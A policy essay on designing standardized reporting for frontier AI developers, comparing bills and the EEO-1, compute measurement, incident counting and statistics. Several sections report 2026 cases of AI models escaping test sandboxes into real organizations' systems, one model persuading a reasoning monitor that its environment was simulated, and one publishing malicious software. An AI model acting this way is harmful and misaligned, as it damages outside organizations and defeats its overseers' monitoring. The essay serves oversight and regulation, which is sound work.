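In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page draft does not name Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). But a company spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

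The draft sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, as Europe does, and adds a revenue test of $500 million. The largest developers would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within days and pay outside evaluators to examine their models every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of mass harm would have 72 hours to tell the department. Several penalty amounts were still blank. The draft turned a June policy paper into bill text. In that paper, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish a summary of their safety tests and, at least every six months, a report on risk.

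Under this plan the government would learn much of what it knew from the evaluators, so their independence would be important. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that they would not need a license and could certify themselves. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that an evaluator picked by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. This is a good argument for also having developers file some figures directly with the government. Officials could check the evaluators' reports against those figures, which a company could not change by hiring a friendlier evaluator.

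Both bills would preempt, or override, state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, no state could adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Despite the word "new," the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the existing laws SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and apply general laws that do not single out developers.

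A state could not get around this by requiring numbers instead of narratives. The clause covers any disclosure about a model's training or deployment that relates to catastrophic risk, so it would probably block a California requirement to report training compute. The bill's June draft limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July has no end date. If Congress passed it, states could no longer test different reporting forms to see which worked best.

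In return, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and risk summaries filed with the federal government, and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules. This resembles the EEOC's 1966 deal with state agencies, though the states had more bargaining power then.

Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would preempt much the same laws and would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language after safety advocates attacked the draft. But in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, continued to defend common federal standards for incident reporting and the public disclosure of tests. His position on incident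 reporting is reasonable, given how differently the present laws treat a theft. But a single weak definition would be worse than several inconsistent ones if it meant that no government heard about the theft.

### How close any of them come to the EEO-1

The table below compares the main filings. The last column shows whether every filer must send the government the same set of numbers on a regular schedule.

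| Law or proposal | Who files | Main filings | Recipient | Penalty | Same numbers from everyone, regularly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEO-1, in force since 1966 | Employers with 100 or more workers | Yearly head counts | EEOC | Court order to file; fine or prison for willful falsehoods | Yes |
| Commerce Department survey, proposed 2024 and abandoned | Companies with training runs above 10^26 operations or very large clusters | Quarterly notices, then answers to questions | Commerce Department | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | Possibly |
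| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports in 15 days; quarterly summaries of internal risk | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Registration; incident reports in 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
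| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Incident reports; yearly independent audits from 2028 | State officials | Civil penalties | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Notice of large models; technical records on request; incident reports | AI Office | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million | No, but a standard form exists |
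| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Registration; incident reports in 72 hours; quarterly summaries of internal risk; audits | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No |
| Anthropic's draft, proposed | Large developers of models above 10^25 operations | Incident reports; outside evaluations every 180 days | Commerce Department | Partly blank | No |

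Lawmakers had reasons to prefer narrative reports to numerical ones. In 1966 officials knew which numbers they wanted, because employers had been counting workers for decades and the law was about who got hired. Nobody has found a comparable number for the danger of an AI model. A narrative can also describe a risk that the form's designers did not anticipate. But narratives lack the EEO-1's main advantage of letting officials compare one company's answers with those of all the others.

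A regulator could probably get comparable figures most quickly by combining the European form with the American reporting schedule. It could take the form's entries for compute, energy and distribution, add a few of the questions about internal use that Charnock and colleagues suggest, and require developers to submit the answers every quarter with the written summary. Developers that sell in Europe must already keep several of these figures, so the added cost would be small.

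The FRONTIER Act might allow this without further legislation. The Under Secretary could issue rules on the "formats" of the required reports and add to the information required in incident reports. The EEOC had broader authority when it designed its form, because section 709(c) lets the commission prescribe the reports themselves. The bill requires a quarterly summary of a risk assessment, and a developer could argue in court that requiring total computing power or staff numbers would add new content, not set a format. The sponsors could prevent that dispute by adding a sentence that lets the Under Secretary specify figures for the summary.

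Like the EEOC, the Commerce Department would need White House approval for such a form under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The act applies only to forms sent to ten or more respondents, and there may be fewer large frontier developers than that. But the government's regulations presume that a survey of a whole industry meets the minimum.

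## What compute, deployment and incident figures can show

If a regulator required figures from AI developers, someone would have to define what to count. This was fairly easy for the EEOC because an employee is a person on the payroll. Two clerks counting the staff of the same shop would get nearly the same total, even if they disagreed about who was a manager. Deployments and incidents are harder to define, and two engineers counting them at the same AI company could get very different totals, both for good reasons. Training compute is easier to count because it has a natural unit, but a company still has to decide which operations to include.

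### Measuring training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The 6 comes from the work done on each parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 training tokens, the estimate is

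6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

which is slightly above the threshold in California's law.

N should include only active parameters, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model had 2 × 10^12 parameters and used a quarter of them for each token, a company that entered the total would report four times the true compute.

A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice and the running time. If it trained the example model on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and got 40 percent of that speed, the run would have taken about 69 days. If a form asked for parameters, tokens, chips and days, an official could calculate the compute in two ways, and a developer that wanted to understate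 it would have to falsify several entries consistently.

The form would also have to specify which work counts. Developers run many small experiments before the main training run, abandon some runs partway, and use older models to write training text for new ones. The formula omits this work. It is also poorly suited to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. The model may write hundreds of attempts for every one that teaches it much, and writing them takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A company that counted only the tokens it trained on could leave out most of the computing used in reinforcement learning.

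### Checking a compute figure

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments can track frontier AI because it depends on huge, expensive data centers and on chips from very few suppliers. A regulator could ask chip sellers how many chips they delivered to each developer, and cloud companies how much chip time each developer rented. Google designs its own chips, so for Google the regulator would need the manufacturer's records.

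Electricity meters provide another check. If each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the training run uses 70 megawatts for 69 days, or about 116 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported a tenth of the true compute would have to explain more than 100 gigawatt-hours of additional electricity use. It might say the chips had used that electricity to serve customers, and the power company could not contradict it.

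Chip deliveries, rentals and power use limit how much a company can have computed in total, but they do not show how much went into any one model. Companies should therefore have to report on the form how they divided their chip time among training, experiments, customers, internal use and idling. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so a company that hides a training run has to inflate another entry, which its billing records may contradict.

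Belfield also describes a technical check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The check shows whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. A chip serving customers would presumably be slow to answer too, so the auditor would need the company's usage reports to interpret the result. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive such reports in anonymized form, possibly followed later by inspections.

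### Why compute is only a proxy

Governments use compute to estimate a model's capabilities because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Compute is a reasonable guide when the differences are enormous. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2, and GPT-4 is far more capable. Compute is a much poorer guide to which of two models trained with similar amounts is more dangerous.

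Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less compute. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites.

Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. A small model with 2 × 10^10 parameters and 10^13 training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the figure for the example model. If it was trained on the example model's output, it may have much more than a hundredth of that model's ability. A reporting form could include a question about which other models' output was used in training.

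A model's abilities also depend on the compute used after training. The example model takes about 10^12 operations to write one token. A user who lets it think for a million tokens uses a thousand times as much compute as one who lets it think for a thousand, and may get a far better answer. The training figure is the same for both. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that this extra thinking can raise a model's effective abilities well beyond what its training compute would suggest.

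They also point out that a shift of computing power and staff toward internal use can show how fast a company is automating its own research. So the breakdown of chip time, which the regulator needs anyway to check the training figure, may be more informative than that figure.

### Counting use by customers

Figures on outside use indicate how many people a fault in a model could affect. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as a possible alternative to compute for deciding which developers a rule should cover. They also advise that policymakers be able to replace a measure that stops working, as well as adjust its threshold.

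A user is harder to define than an employee. One person may have three accounts, while a single business account may serve a million hospital patients through a help desk. Volume is easier to measure, since developers charge many customers by the token and keep billing records that an auditor could check. But token counts also rise when a model generates more reasoning to answer the same question, and developers divide text into tokens differently, so a billion tokens at one company may represent more text than a billion at another.

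Developers know less about the sectors their models are used in. A developer that sells access through an app maker may not know what the app's users do for work. It could classify a random sample of conversations by sector, but the sample would leave out customers whose contracts forbid the developer to read their data. A developer that publishes its model's weights knows even less. It can count downloads, but it can't measure use because anyone can run the model on their own computers.

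To show how autonomous their models are, developers could report on the form how long the models work without a person steering them. They should report what share of the work runs for seconds, minutes, hours or days, because an average would be misleading. If 99 tasks last one minute and one lasts 20 hours, the average is 13 minutes, which isn't close to the length of any of them.

### Reporting use inside the company

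Researchers have usually treated a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it, a definition that Charnock and colleagues think is too narrow. Suppose a developer uses a model to write training code from March onward and releases the model to the public in June. Under the usual definition, the internal deployment ends in June, even though the model is still writing training code.

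They would instead count any model, released or not, that does "privileged tasks," which shape the company's own research and infrastructure. Examples include generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the systems that train them. This definition is closer to the risk that regulators care about, because a flawed model could corrupt its successors whether or not the public has access to it. It still leaves borderline cases, such as a model that only summarizes research papers for staff.

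The proposed disclosures fall into four categories, the first of which is capabilities. Developers would report test scores, the share of internal computing that goes to privileged work, and how their internal models relate to their public ones. If an internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had. The risks are that competitors might learn of a new training run long before the model's release, or speed up their own research if they saw a rival shift computing power to internal use. Some of the tests are also expensive and hard to run reliably, and the strongest models may soon score too high on them for the results to mean much.

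Charnock and colleagues would let developers measure internal computing in operations, chip-hours or tokens, but the reported figure would depend on the unit. Suppose a company's privileged models process a tenth of its internal tokens but have ten times as many active parameters as its other models. Their share of internal computing would be 10 percent measured in tokens and about 53 percent measured in operations. A regulator would have to choose one unit for all developers. Charnock and colleagues would also average the figure over only the month before publication, so quarterly reports would leave two of every three months unmeasured.

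On usage, developers would report which tasks their models do, how long the models run without human steering and how much of their work people review. This would help outsiders judge how much damage an accident could do. It could also reveal how a company works or attract unwelcome attention from regulators. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality cannot fully prevent that attention, since a confidential report may well alarm the regulator that reads it. They argue that a company is still better off finding problems early.

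The safety category covers monitoring, tests of whether safeguards can be fooled, and scores on tests for misaligned behavior. Outsiders can find weaknesses that a company has missed. David Rein of the independent evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But details about monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let companies describe their alignment training fairly openly but show the details of their safeguards only to regulators and trusted evaluators.

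The governance category includes forbidden uses, access to the models, rules for staff and how often the company reviews its practices. This information would help outsiders judge whether a few insiders had too much control over a powerful system. But a company that must publish unfavorable findings has a reason not to look for them, and a company with weak rules can excuse itself by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

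Charnock and colleagues recognize that companies may resist answering everything, so they give priority to four items that they consider valuable and not too burdensome:

- which worrying behaviors the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it uses
- what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

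Only the last item requires a number, so an official would find the answers almost as hard to compare as California's quarterly summaries. The questions on computing share and unsteered running time would be more useful for a standard return, although they are not on the short list. The review figure could also mislead, since a tired engineer who approves 200 changes a day may produce a high percentage but catch few problems.

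They considered asking for the number of internal deployments running at one time but gave it a lower priority. This seems right, because one company might count 10,000 copies of a coding agent as one deployment and another might count them as 10,000.

They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. They acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to verify the reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because their published safety frameworks leave a record that could later prove them wrong. This is reassuring only if someone can eventually find out the truth. Outside access is a stronger safeguard, and they cite the example of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each letting METR examine their most capable internal models.

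### What counts as an incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

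California's law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. If a break-in at another company hurts nobody, it can easily fall outside the law's other categories too, as National Law Review describes them. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, thought the governor should have accepted his broader original bill. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen the law.

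A lower threshold would bring in more reports, and officials would need a way to sort them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the choices California faces in implementing the law. One option is a severity scale like the one for nuclear events, which runs from 1 to 7 and on which only the top four levels are called accidents. An AI scale might run from an escape attempt that safeguards stopped, through entry into an outside system, theft or destruction of data, and injury, to mass death.

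The lowest level would cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They are more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. But they are easier to overlook, and companies will disagree about how close a miss has to be before they should report it.

### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, Anthropic asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open, and the models broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic began its search on July 23, found the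 incidents the next day and contacted the organizations on July 27. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. All three companies had been using tests from the same contractor, Irregular. The table shows how long each case took to become public.

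| Developer | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one incident | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April to July 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
| Google | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
| Meta | Not given | August 6, 2026 |

Suppose developers had been required to file a return two weeks after the end of each quarter, listing any case in which a model entered an outside system without permission. Anthropic would have honestly reported none in April or July and four in October. An official who plotted the totals by filing date would have seen a sudden rise in October, although the incidents had begun in January. The form therefore needs separate entries for when an incident happened and when the company discovered it, and companies need a way to correct earlier returns.

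Outside trackers repeat the same errors. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, listed three affected organizations on September 1, before Anthropic had disclosed the fourth incident.

### How counts depend on looking

A developer can report only the incidents it finds. If one company has 40 incidents and finds four, while another has ten and finds eight, the second will look twice as dangerous.

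The incidents that a company misses may also be the worst ones. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The tools that review a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's arguments led the monitor to classify the model's environment as simulated. Anthropic's tools for blocking dangerous actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably.

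A form should therefore ask how many records a company searched and how it searched them, but the answers will need careful reading. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By September it knew of seven among some 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell nearly 3,000-fold, mostly because the later search included huge numbers of records unrelated to hacking.

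Companies also need to count incidents in the same way. Anthropic counted four runs against the same organization as one incident. It also counted one incident when Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Google's models entered three companies' systems, which could be counted as one incident or three. Counting affected organizations would be clearer, though a company may not know every organization affected.

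Reports from outsiders could expose some omissions. California's reporting portal accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But such reports would not have helped with the organizations that did not know anyone had broken in.

### Facts before explanations

Google had not disclosed its incident earlier because, its vice president of security engineering said, "the model acted appropriately." *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models took no information from the three companies, apparently because they had detected that they were in the wrong systems. One of Anthropic's models also stopped after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic disclosed that case within a week of finding it.

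If companies had to report whether a model had entered an outside system without permission, both companies would have to say yes. A question about whether a model had misbehaved would let each company decide what counted as misbehavior. On the EEO-1, employers similarly report how many Black managers they have, not whether they discriminate.

Explanations can also change after a report. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Further analysis had shown that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and to pursue their tasks recklessly. If a form had required a single cause within days, the first explanation might have stayed on file.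 It would be better to ask for the basic facts quickly and the explanation later.

A single severity grade would also have caused problems. In July, Anthropic judged that the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact, because the model had obtained credentials and reached a database of real records. But Anthropic later found the behavior of Mythos 5 more worrying. A form could have separate grades for the harm done and the model's behavior.

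A report should also record the conditions under which each incident occurred. The models in Anthropic's tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in its public products, and Anthropic thinks the behavior seen in those tests is unlikely in ordinary use. A developer that runs more of these tests will tend to have more test incidents, even if its public products are safer.

It is sometimes unclear who should report an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). If the tester and the developer both reported such an event, a regulator could count it twice unless the reports shared a reference number.

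Despite these difficulties, incident reports could have been useful in 2026 if they had named the contractor. A regulator with reports from Anthropic, Google and Meta would have seen the same contractor, Irregular, in all three, a pattern no single developer could have seen in its own records. If Google or Irregular had noticed the May incident at the time and had been required to report it, the regulator could have warned Irregular's other clients, perhaps in time to prevent some of Anthropic's incidents.

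Standard tests could supplement the counts. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. These rates do not depend on whether anyone notices an accident. But Anthropic is cautious about them because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

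### A sample return

The form below is for an invented developer in the third quarter of 2026. It uses the model from the compute example and leaves out the company's name, its contractors and any written explanations.

| Question | Answer | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of chips available, each capable of 10^15 operations per second | 200,000 | Sales, cloud and power records |
| Use of chip time | Training 24%, experiments 28%, customers 33%, internal use 10%, idle 5% | Data center logs; must total 100% |
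| Largest model trained | 5 × 10^11 active parameters, 4 × 10^13 tokens, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | The 6ND formula; chips and days used |
| Further training of that model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Chip time |
| Other models it learned from | None | Inspection of training records |
| Tokens processed for customers | 50 trillion | Billing records |
| Share of those tokens from tasks running over an hour without a person steering | 12% | Service logs |
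| Tokens processed for internal use | 15 trillion | Chip time |
| Share of internal computing spent on privileged tasks, in FLOP | 70% | Internal logs |
| Changes to training systems that a human expert reviewed | 62% | Sample of changes |
| Outside organizations whose systems a model entered without permission | April–June: 1, found July 20; July–September: 0 | Reports from those organizations |
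| Attempts that safeguards stopped | 14 | Security logs |
| Cybersecurity test runs searched for incidents | 90,000 of 120,000 | Repeat search by an outsider |

The zero for July through September is provisional, because the company still has a quarter of its test runs to search and may find incidents in them. The 14 stopped attempts are hard to interpret. The number could rise because models have become more likely to make such attempts or because the company has become better at detecting them.

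The compute and token figures are more useful because an official can check them against each other. In this return, the company spent 33 percent of its chip time on 50 trillion customer tokens and 10 percent on 15 trillion internal tokens, so each token took about the same amount of chip time in both cases. If it had reported only 5 trillion internal tokens for the same 10 percent, each internal token would have taken about three times as much chip time as a customer token. The official would then have reason to ask whether the company was using its chips inefficiently or its staff were working with a much larger, unreleased model.

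## Whether figures from a few AI developers can be compared statistically

An official can check a return like the invented one above for internal consistency, because its compute and token figures have to fit together. The EEOC compared each employer with many others and looked for outliers. It could do this because it had tens of thousands of filers, a benchmark for each of them, a law that already forbade the conduct the figures might reveal, and workforces that changed slowly enough for a yearly count to stay roughly accurate. None of these four conditions fully holds for frontier AI developers. A regulator could make up for much of this, mostly by using comparisons other than those between developers.

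### Eight developers

Suppose eight equally safe developers, whose systems get the same amount of use, file yearly incident counts, and each averages five reportable incidents a year. By chance alone, the highest count would typically be about eight and the lowest about two. A newspaper could then accurately report that one developer had four times as many incidents as another. Some developer has to rank last, so ranking last is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

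With so few filers, the usual thresholds of two or three standard deviations hardly work either. Say an official has no outside benchmark, so she measures how far each developer is from the average of the eight and uses the spread of their figures as the standard deviation. In a group of n, no figure can be further from the average than

(n − 1)/√n

standard deviations, which for eight developers is about 2.5. If seven of them reported one incident each and the eighth reported a thousand, the eighth would still be only 2.5 standard deviations out, because its own figure pulls up both the average and the spread. A threshold of three would never catch anyone.

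Comparing two developers directly avoids that problem. Suppose Developer A reports 12 incidents and Developer B reports 4, with equal use. If both have the same underlying rate, each of the 16 incidents was equally likely to happen at A or B, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is 2,517 in 65,536, or 0.038. Doubling this to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.08. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this wide about one time in 13, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Counts of 24 and 8 would have the same ratio and a p-value of 0.007, but serious incidents are rare, and regulators aim to reduce them.

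The test also assumes that the official picked A and B before she saw the figures. Eight developers make 28 pairs, so if she looks for wide gaps, she should expect up to two pairs this far apart even when all eight developers are equally safe. The test further assumes that incidents happen independently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins that all happened in one contractor's misconfigured tests, so they may be better evidence of one faulty arrangement than of four separate failures.

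### The reward for poor detection

Suppose that Developer A detects 90 percent of its incidents and Developer B detects 30 percent. A's 12 reports and B's 4 then each represent about 13 actual incidents (12 ÷ 0.9 and 4 ÷ 0.3). The two are equally safe, and the official has singled out the one with better monitoring. If that brings A bad publicity or an inspection, A can avoid a repeat next year without lying, by leaving a few engineering jobs unfilled so that it monitors as poorly as B.

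Companies also miss things by accident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document of that name, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. Classifiers are programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. If Anthropic had been filing quarterly counts of such requests, it would probably have filed several counts that were too low without knowing it.

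A law can weaken the incentive to hide incidents by penalizing developers for failing to report them. A developer that reported an incident on time would owe nothing for the incident itself, but would face a heavy fine if a victim or a government tester revealed it first. A complete amnesty would go too far, because a developer could then be reckless without penalty as long as it kept good records. The regulator could limit the protection to incidents the company could not reasonably have foreseen, though lawyers would dispute which incidents qualified.

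The other remedy is to measure each developer's detection rate. Inspectors could plant 100 staged break-ins in each developer's logs and count how many its monitors found. If the monitors caught 90 at A and 30 at B, the official could divide each company's reports by its detection rate and see that the estimated totals were about equal. The correction is accurate only if monitors catch real break-ins at the same rate as staged ones, and real ones may be harder to spot.

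Ecologists have a way to do this without planting anything, which they use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Two people search the same logs separately. If the first finds n₁ incidents, the second finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose the developer finds 12 incidents and an outside auditor finds 10, of which 8 were already on the developer's list. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so the developer found about 80 percent. Anthropic's second, much larger search in 2026 found all four known incidents again and no others as serious, so by this formula Anthropic had missed none of this severity. That is encouraging, but both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts. If the AI overlooked the same incidents both times, the formula would not count them.

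### No benchmark and no settled offense

The EEOC could use census figures on qualified workers to estimate how many Black craft workers a fair employer in a given city would have. Nobody can say how many incidents a careful AI developer would have per trillion tokens, or what share of its models' work should run without supervision. Each developer could instead be compared with the average of the others, but, as with advertising agencies, that would hide any failing common to the whole industry, and developers that hire the same contractors are likely to make the same mistakes. For the most serious events, such as a model causing deaths, the sensible benchmark is zero, so a single case is reason enough to investigate without a statistical test.

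The lack of a legal standard is a bigger problem. Title VII had already banned discriminatory hiring when the first EEO-1 reports arrived, so a large shortfall of workers from one group suggested a particular offense. No law requires a developer to have people review a set share of the changes to its training systems, so the hypothetical developer that reported 62 percent has not broken the law by falling short. American laws on frontier models mainly punish developers for failing to report, reporting falsely or departing from their own safety frameworks.

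Figures can at least help show whether a developer has violated its own framework. If the framework promises that an expert will review every change, and the developer reports that experts reviewed 62 percent, that is evidence of a violation, and an official doesn't need another company's figure for comparison. The same figure wouldn't show a violation by a developer that promised only "appropriate review", so using figures this way would encourage vague promises.

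Regulators could also collect figures for some years before anyone decides what to forbid. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy," meaning rules that help produce the knowledge needed to write better rules. This is a respectable purpose for a reporting duty, but it differs from the EEOC's. Until an agency knows what counts as too much, it can only use the figures to describe the industry, not to audit it.

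### How much changes in a year

A plant that replaces 5 percent of its workers a year will look much the same from one EEO-1 report to the next. AI changes faster, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has a way to measure how much. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve passes 50 percent. The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model runs, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

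Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated on November 20 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). EEO-1 figures have often been about six months old by the filing deadline. An AI return that old would describe models with less than a third of the current time horizon. With quarterly filing, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between returns.

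A longer time horizon does not make a model proportionally more dangerous, and the tasks used to measure it are tidier than most real work. But supervision that a developer describes in its return might be adequate for models that handle one-hour tasks and still fall well short for models that handle 27-hour tasks. An official reading last year's return could not tell that models had since reached the longer tasks.

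The measure also goes out of date. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it noted that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included, and that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, with the other 26 times estimated. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks, and the November figures come from a new, harder set. To compare a 2025 score with a 2026 one, a regulator would have to run the old model on the new tasks. The EEOC has revised its form only a few times in sixty years, because it is still counting the same thing, employees. An AI form should therefore refer to a list of tests that the agency can replace without a new rule.

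Reporting frequency is the easiest of the four conditions to deal with, because money can pay for more frequent filing but can't greatly increase the number of frontier developers. California already requires summaries of internal risk every three months. METR's tests on a model typically take at least one to two weeks, which would probably fit a quarterly schedule.

### Comparisons that could work

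A regulator with eight filers can have far more than eight rows of data. If each developer reports on five models every month, a year's returns contain 480 rows. But rows from one company resemble each other, because the same people built and monitor the models. If ρ is the correlation between two rows from the same developer and m is the number of rows each developer files, the number of independent rows they are worth is

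effective rows = total rows / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m, the number of rows per company, is 60. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between rows from the same company, the 480 rows carry about as much information as 70 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, about as much as 16. The additional rows help answer questions about models, customers or sectors, such as whether models give more dangerous advice at hospital help desks than at bank ones. They add little on whether one company is less careful than the rest, because there are still only eight companies.

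The most promising comparison is between a developer's current figures and its own past figures. Suppose a company draws a random sample of 100,000 conversations each quarter, and its monitors find 40 harmful answers in the spring and 70 in the summer. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. If the monitors catch only 30 percent of harmful answers, the true numbers are about 133 and 233, but the increase is still 75 percent. The official does not need to know the detection rate, because it cancels out as long as it does not change. The same is true of the company's definition of a harmful answer and its customers' habits. Economists gained the same advantage when they followed individual workplaces before and after they became federal contractors.

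Detection rates change, so a company that buys better monitors will suddenly seem more dangerous. It should run the old and new monitors side by side for a quarter, or search its old transcripts again with the new monitor, and report both figures.

Anthropic already compares its models' rate of improvement with that of an earlier period. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models' capabilities improve, compared with the fastest sustained period before AI was contributing much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made a similar comparison using an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that scores for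 Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Comparing a developer with its own past works only if someone measured that past properly, and it can miss a developer whose practices have always been poor.

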